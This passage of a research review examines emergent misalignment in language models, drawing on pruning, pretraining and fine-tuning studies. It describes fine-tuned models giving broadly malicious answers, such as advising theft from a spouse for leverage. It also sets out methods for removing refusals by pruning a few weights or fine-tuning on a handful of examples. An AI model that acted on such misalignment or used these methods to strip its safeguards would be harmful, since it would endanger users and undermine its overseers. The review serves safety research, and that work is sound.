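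The questionnaire raises a problem for the simplest persona account. When the original models played the toxic characters that the researchers tried, they gave low scores to care and fairness. But most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high scores to nearly every moral value. A manipulative character might also claim to care about fairness, however.

If collapse accounts for part of emergent misalignment, forbidden behaviors could fail together even if they were not linked before, because the harmful fine-tuning itself would remove the distinctions between them. That would weaken the bundling view and the pretraining view, which both assume the link existed before that fine-tuning.

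### Changing the pretraining text

If pretraining text shapes which characters a model can become, changing that text should change later misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

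The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios related to the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
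| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples extended to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't only memorized the right choices. The effect also persisted after all four models received the same instruction tuning and preference optimization. When the prompt then asked for good behavior, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

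But a model's usual behavior is different from how far misalignment spreads after harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues report that all four models still became emergently misaligned after narrow harmful training. Changing the pretraining text about AI therefore wasn't enough to remove the link between bad behaviors. This fits the pretraining view, since the models were still trained on text about human villains. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so bad examples in pretraining don't simply carry through to the finished assistant.

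Askin and colleagues measured the spread itself, but in a much simpler setting. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which each task has two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labeled misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, trained the model to give the aligned ones, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

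As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task and stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. On the hardest task, the spread also grew from 20% to 37% of the misalignment on the task and domain used for fine-tuning, so the increase can't be explained only by the model learning the misaligned answers better. Pretraining can therefore affect how far a later failure spreads, at least in a small model whose "misaligned" answers have no harmful meaning.

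## What pruning shows about alignment training and harmful output

A link between bad behaviors could form in pretraining and strengthen later. The best evidence that safety training strengthens it comes from pruning experiments, which compare how easily researchers can remove harmful output before and after that training.

### An earlier method for removing refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used pruning to find the weights behind refusals in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored how much each weight mattered to refusals and to ordinary answers, then deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Deleting under 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model ended nearly all its refusals of harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six reasoning and reading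 tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

When the team deleted the weights most important to refusals without sparing those on the second list, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusing and ordinary language use therefore share many of their most important weights, and only a small remainder serves refusal alone. Wei and colleagues suggested that safety training may be so easy to undo because so few weights serve only refusal.

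Orgad and colleagues adapted the method to look for the weights a model uses to write harmful answers. How a model writes these answers is a separate question from how it refuses, because a single refusal mechanism could block many unrelated harmful abilities.

### How the score selects weights

The team first collected harmful answers by removing a model's refusals and giving it 412 harmful requests. For each weight w, it then calculated

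score = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the penalty −ln p for the harmful answer, and the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that penalty rises as w increases. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −w × ∂L/∂w. A negative score therefore means that deleting the weight makes the harmful answer less likely.

The team made a second list using 412 harmless instructions and their answers. For this list it ignored the sign of the score, because it wanted to protect any weight with a large effect on ordinary answers. It deleted the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except those near the top of the second list. Three invented weights show how this works:

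| Weight | Value | Gradient on the harmful answer | Score | Importance to ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | Keep |
| C | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.40 | Keep |

Deleting A raises the penalty by about 0.20, which multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by e^−0.2, or about 0.82. Deleting B lowers the penalty and makes the harmful answer more likely. C contributes most to the harmful answer, but ordinary answers also depend on it. Wei and colleagues had ignored the sign on both lists, which would have put A and B in the same group despite their opposite effects.

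The score is an approximation. It assumes that the gradient stays constant as a weight is reduced to zero, and it considers one weight at a time. If two weights can compensate for each other, deleting either one alone changes little, so the score can miss both.

### How much harmful output disappears

Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct, deleting between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.0005% is 40,000 weights.

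These models refuse most harmful requests, so the team had to bypass the refusals to see what the models could still write. In the milder test, the team supplied a compliant opening for the model's reply. In the harsher one, it also disabled refusals by pruning the weights responsible for them. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful it was.

With compliant openings, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in the smaller Qwen. Both models lost four percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The effect carried over to requests translated into Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where Llama's score fell from 0.107 to 0.007, although its unpruned score was already low.

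Pruning removed less of the harmful ability on the harsher test, which used 150 requests from a collection that the team had not used to choose which weights to prune. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. A good deal of harmful ability can survive pruning, especially in the largest model.

Two controls indicate that the choice of weights matters. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size, in the same parts of the network, had almost no effect on harmful output or ordinary abilities. Deleting the next-ranked weights on the harmful list also reduced harmful output, but by less, and by much less in both Qwen models. The selected weights are therefore among the most important for harmful output, but other weights contribute too.

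The team also tried to delete factual recall in the same way. Harmful output fell roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method can't cleanly remove every ability. But factual recall is unusually broad, and harmful answers need facts. A narrow harmless skill, such as writing recipes or answering in French, would be a better comparison. If post-training also made those skills easier to remove, the change would have little to do with safety.

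Pruning also impaired ordinary abilities in one area that standard tests don't cover. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The smaller Qwen still usually answered, but it apologized first in 73% of cases, up from none. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that the pruned weights are tied to subjects the models have learned to refuse, since some requests for financial advice are harmful. That would fit the bundling view, but harmless finance questions also resemble harmful ones in ordinary text, so the connection could have formed before refusal training.

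### Whether different harms use the same weights

The bundling view requires that harmful output depend on a small set of weights, and that the weights for malware overlap with those for hate speech.

To test this, Orgad and colleagues used harmful answers of one type to choose which weights to prune, then measured the effect on another type. They excluded any request that belonged to both types, such as one for malware that steals personal data, and checked the rest by hand. In all three models, pruning weights chosen from one type of harm substantially reduced harmful output of the other types. For instance, pruning weights chosen from malware answers reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for hurting people.

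The lists of weights also overlapped. The team measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 weights with 20 in common have an index of 20/180, or 0.11. Two harmful lists consistently had a higher index than a harmful list and a factual-recall list, which had almost nothing in common.

This is good evidence that the harmful answers share something in the model's weights, but it may not be a concept of harm. Every harmful answer came from a model complying with a request it would normally refuse, so the shared weights could be involved in answering such requests, whatever the subject. A useful control would be to choose weights using answers to requests that a model refuses for reasons other than harm, such as questions about its own system prompt. If pruning those weights also reduced malware, the common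 factor would be forbidden answers in general, which would fit bundling better than a shared concept of harm would.

### Before and after alignment training

To find out where this arrangement comes from, Orgad and colleagues pruned models at different stages of training. They tried many amounts of pruning on each model and recorded the largest reduction in harmful output that kept the loss of factual recall within a set limit. The table shows these reductions in percent, measured with refusals disabled. The figures come from the April 2026 version of the paper.

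| Model | At most 10% of recall lost | At most 20% lost | At most 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after instruction tuning | 29 | 40 | 52 |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference optimization | 37 | 94 | 98 |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 29 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 27 | 40 | 86 |

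Mistral's developers tuned their model to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. At the 20% limit, pruning cut its harmful output by 40%, compared with 97% for Llama. The Olmo results are more informative because each training stage starts from the model produced by the previous stage. At the same limit, the reduction rose from 40% to 94% with preference optimization. On this evidence, harmful output became much easier to separate from factual recall at that stage.

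The cuts are larger than those on the 150 held-out requests because the team tested these models on requests from the same collection it had used to choose which weights to prune, and because it reported the most effective amount of pruning within each limit. The table is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how much harmful ability pruning removes.

The jump is probably real, even though the three Olmo stages look alike at the 10% limit, because the results in that column depend heavily on where the limit falls. The current version of the paper sets limits in percentage points of accuracy instead. With a limit of 5 points, the cuts are 39% after instruction tuning, 83% after preference optimization and 73% after reinforcement learning. The preference-optimized model answered 44% of the questions correctly, so losing 10% of its recall means losing 4.4 points. Raising the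 limit from there to 5 points, about half a point, took the cut from 37% to 83%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by more than half a point.

### What changed during training

The team disabled refusals only in post-trained models. For base models, it used only compliant openings, so the comparison between base and post-trained models has to use that milder test. With a limit of 5 points of accuracy, the cuts in harmful output were:

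| Family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |

In Llama and Olmo, the post-trained model was far more separable than the base model, but the two Qwen base models were already almost as separable as their post-trained versions. Orgad and colleagues point out that these Qwen base models gave refusals or warnings in 40% to 48% of their replies before any pruning, which suggests that their pretraining text included examples of safe assistant behavior. If so, some of the safety training had effectively happened during pretraining. Alternatively, ordinary pretraining may produce high separability by itself, at least in larger models. The results are consistent with both explanations.

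Mistral's separability rose from 18.3% to 65.5% without any safety training, which also makes an explanation based on safety training harder to support. Much of that rise disappeared once the team disabled refusals. Before pruning, the instruction-tuned Mistral refused or warned in 40% of its replies, a tendency it had presumably learned from its instruction data. Pruning raised that share to 83%.

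More than half of the total increase in Olmo's separability came before post-training. Separability was 37% after the main phase of pretraining, 46% after the phase that mixed in instruction data, and 70% after further pretraining on long documents. The instruction data may have caused some of this early increase.

It is also unclear which part of post-training matters. Latif and colleagues found that nearly all of Olmo's refusals arrive with instruction tuning, so on a simple account of bundling, most of the bundling should happen at that stage. But with refusals disabled, pruning reduced the instruction-tuned model's harmful output by only 39% within a limit of 10 points. It reduced the base model's by 47% within the same limit. The base model was tested with compliant openings instead of disabled refusals, which is a fair substitute because it refused less after pruning than before. Instruction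 tuning taught the model to refuse, but apparently didn't make harmful output any more separable.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds refusals in front of the model's harmful abilities, and that longer training, possibly the preference optimization itself, then concentrates those abilities in fewer weights. In their tests with compliant openings, Olmo refused or gave warnings 46% of the time after instruction tuning and 79% after preference optimization. The model had become better at turning back from a harmful answer it had begun, which may require changes to how it writes such answers as well as to how it begins a reply. Using a quite different method, Moskvoretskii's team also found that preference optimization weakened Olmo's evil persona vector more than any other training stage did.

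But safety was only a small part of that stage's training. The change could come from the safety examples, from learning to prefer good answers to bad ones, or from more training of any kind. Orgad and colleagues say that separating these would take a controlled study. Someone could rerun Olmo's preference optimization without the safety prompts and repeat the pruning. If the cut still jumped to about 94%, refusal training would not be the cause.

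Model size also affects how separable harmful output is. Among the post-trained Qwen models, harmful output was inseparable from factual recall at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a considerable loss of capability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Alignment training therefore isn't enough to separate the two in a small model.

### Separable and shared are different things

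The comparison between stages measures how far harmful output depends on weights that ordinary tasks don't need. It doesn't measure how far different harms depend on the same weights, which is what the bundling view is about.

Suppose that in a base model, malware and hate speech both depend on the same 100 weights, and ordinary writing depends on 90 of them. Pruning that preserves ordinary writing can remove only the other 10, so harmful output hardly falls. After alignment training, both harms still depend on the same 100 weights, but ordinary writing depends on only 10. Pruning can now remove 90, and harmful output collapses. Training has greatly increased the separability of the harms from ordinary writing without linking them more closely to each other, since they shared all 100 weights from the start.

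The reverse is also possible. Malware and hate speech could each depend on their own 50 weights that nothing else uses. Both would be easy to remove, and there would be no reason to expect fine-tuning on one to affect the other.

The central claim of the bundling view is that alignment training ties harms together. To test it, researchers would have to measure the transfer between types of harm before and after that training. Orgad and colleagues compare separability before and after, but they report transfer, and the overlap between lists of weights, only for the three post-trained models, so their results don't test the claim.

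The missing measurement should be fairly easy to make. Comparing lists of weights doesn't require successful pruning, so it would work even in a base model whose harmful output is hard to separate. The Qwen base models are separable enough for the full transfer test. But base models don't reliably answer requests, so the team supplied the first ten tokens of the post-trained model's answer to get harmful answers from them. This text may be less typical of the base model, which could make its scores noisier and its harmful output look less separable than it is.

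Even so, greater separability could affect how failures spread. If harmful fine-tuning strengthens weights that ordinary tasks also use, the damage to those tasks may limit how much it can change the weights. Once few ordinary tasks depend on those weights, fine-tuning can change them more freely. Alignment training could then make an existing link between harms easier to trigger. This would be a weaker form of bundling, and nobody has tested it.

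### Writing harmful text and recognizing it

Orgad and colleagues tested whether models use the same weights to write harmful text as to explain its dangers. They pruned the weights for harmful answers, then tested the models on both tasks.

At first, the pruned models seemed to have lost their understanding, because they refused to discuss harm at all. The smaller Qwen refused 91% of the time when asked whether a request was harmful. The team got around this by starting the replies with neutral words. These are the results, along with the scores for writing harmful answers:

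| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

After pruning removed most of their ability to produce harmful output, both models could still recognize and explain harm, as the separate-mechanisms view predicts. But they became somewhat worse at judging it. Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning, which fits its new reluctance to answer questions about finance.

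Pruning the weights for either refusing or writing harmful text also left the other behavior intact or made it stronger. The lists of weights for writing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm barely overlapped, with Jaccard indexes below 0.033.

Recognizing harm was harder to separate from refusal. One way of pruning refusal cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen identified as harmful from 99% to 18%, and the other cut it to 63%. After one of these interventions, Qwen also gave odd explanations, such as calling a request to pirate software harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. In Llama, the team couldn't remove the ability to detect harm without also ruining the model's factual recall and coherence. Some of these abilities therefore depend on each other even though the weights identified for each hardly overlap.

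Pruning refusal also requires fewer layers than pruning harmful answers. Deleting refusal weights in only five of Llama's 32 layers had the same effect as deleting them throughout the network. Six of 48 layers were enough in one Qwen model, and seven of 64 in the other. For harmful answers, the smallest sufficient range in Llama was 16 layers, and even half the layers were not enough in the Qwen models. The weights behind harmful answers are few, but they are spread across much of the network. Orgad and colleagues say this spread counts against the idea that pruning cuts a single step on the way to a harmful answer.

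Pruning doesn't erase the underlying knowledge from the models. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models regained part of their ability to write harmful answers. Their new answers were often less useful than those of unpruned models given the same training, because they had the numbered steps of a real guide but few working details.

### How the claim about emergent misalignment changed

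The paper's conference page still has the earlier title, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, and an abstract containing the April claim that compression explains emergent misalignment.

The April experiments supported only part of this. The team fine-tuned the three models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. It had each fine-tuned model answer 1,000 more questions on the same subject and used the answers to choose which weights to delete from the original model. It then fine-tuned the pruned model.

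The pruned models gave far fewer malicious answers to questions unrelated to their fine-tuning. For example, when a user had had enough of their husband, an unpruned Qwen fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice worked about as well against another kind. The team counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was outside the subject of the fine-tuning, so bad financial tips from a model trained on risky finance didn't inflate the results.

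But those weights came from models that had already learned to give bad advice, whereas the weights in the main pruning experiments came from answers to openly harmful requests, such as requests for malware. The April explanation assumed that both sets of weights belonged to the same mechanism.

The current version tests that assumption. The team deleted the weights for openly harmful answers, fine-tuned the models on bad advice and counted misaligned answers. The reduction in misaligned answers was "occasional rather than consistent", and much smaller than when the team deleted weights chosen from bad advice. Deleting random weights had no effect. This fits Betley's evidence that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment are separate problems.

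In another new test, the pruned models learned to give bad medical advice as well as the unpruned ones did, even on the examples used to choose which weights to prune. Pruning reduced only the spread to other subjects. This rules out the simple explanation that the behavior spread less because the pruned models couldn't learn the bad advice in the first place, which was the difficulty with Nadaf's attempt to remove a persona during fine-tuning.

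This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment in these models has a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that safety training created that mechanism, because the team didn't repeat the experiment on base models. All three datasets also consist of advice. Other researchers found that bad medical and financial advice shift a model in similar directions while insecure code does not, so the shared weights may be responsible for bad advice rather than for malice in general. The team left out insecure code because it causes little emergent misalignment in models from these families that aren't specialized for programming.

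### Whether fine-tuning acts on the same weights

Two studies of how fine-tuning changes a model suggest that, even if harmful answers share weights, fine-tuning may not cause its damage through those weights.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for the part of a model's weights that stores safety. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should have moved the weights along them more than math training did. In five Llama and Qwen models, about the same share of the weight change lay along those directions for both kinds of training.

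The directions still mattered. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each fine-tuning change that lay along them, it affected both math skill and harmfulness more than the part along the same number of random directions did. Because this was true of both, they concluded that the directions reflect learning in general.

The figures for individual models are less uniform. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, keeping a quarter of the directions raised the harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, by 0.60 when they were alignment directions and by 0.17 when they were random. Accuracy on math problems rose by 4 and 3 points, respectively, so the alignment directions had a much bigger advantage for harm than for math. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, their advantage was bigger for math. Harmfulness rose by 0.49 with alignment directions and 0.31 with random ones, while accuracy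 rose by 8 and 3 points. Llama 2 had unusually extensive refusal training, which might explain the difference, but one model is weak evidence.

The team also compared the directions of the changes from each kind of training. Harmful fine-tuning and alignment training were never the most similar pair in any layer of any model, as they should have been if harmful fine-tuning mainly undid alignment training. In the aligned models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with math training. The result was the same when the team used preference optimization for the safety training. This is further evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning just returns a model to its base state. However, the harmful and math fine-tuning were both short and used the same settings, which may explain part of their similarity.

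These results seem to contradict the clean separation that Orgad and colleagues found, but Orgad's team looked at individual weights, while Ponkshe's looked at the main directions of whole weight matrices. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 0.0005% of the weights is about 84 out of 16.8 million, and changing those 84 by a typical amount would hardly affect the main directions. The models also differed in size. Ponkshe and colleagues studied models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and in that range the pruning experiments on Qwen also showed poor separation or serious side effects.

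Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning undoes refusals by changing the weights behind them. They froze those weights in Llama 2 and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. After fine-tuning on 50 examples with nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. Freezing 67% of all its weights, starting with those most important to refusals, lowered the rate only to 85%. Freezing helped more when the team used only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. The team suggested that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

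If it does, the weakened shared components that the bundling view proposes can't explain the spread. The cause might instead be a general habit of complying that makes the old components irrelevant. But the list of frozen weights may also have been incomplete. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 3.1 using their own method and the earlier one, both interventions worked, yet the two lists of weights overlapped by just 0.02%. Evidently, more than one set of weights can be deleted to disable the same behavior. Neither team froze the weights for harmful answers and then fine-tuned on a single type of harm, which would test whether the spread to other types depends on those weights.
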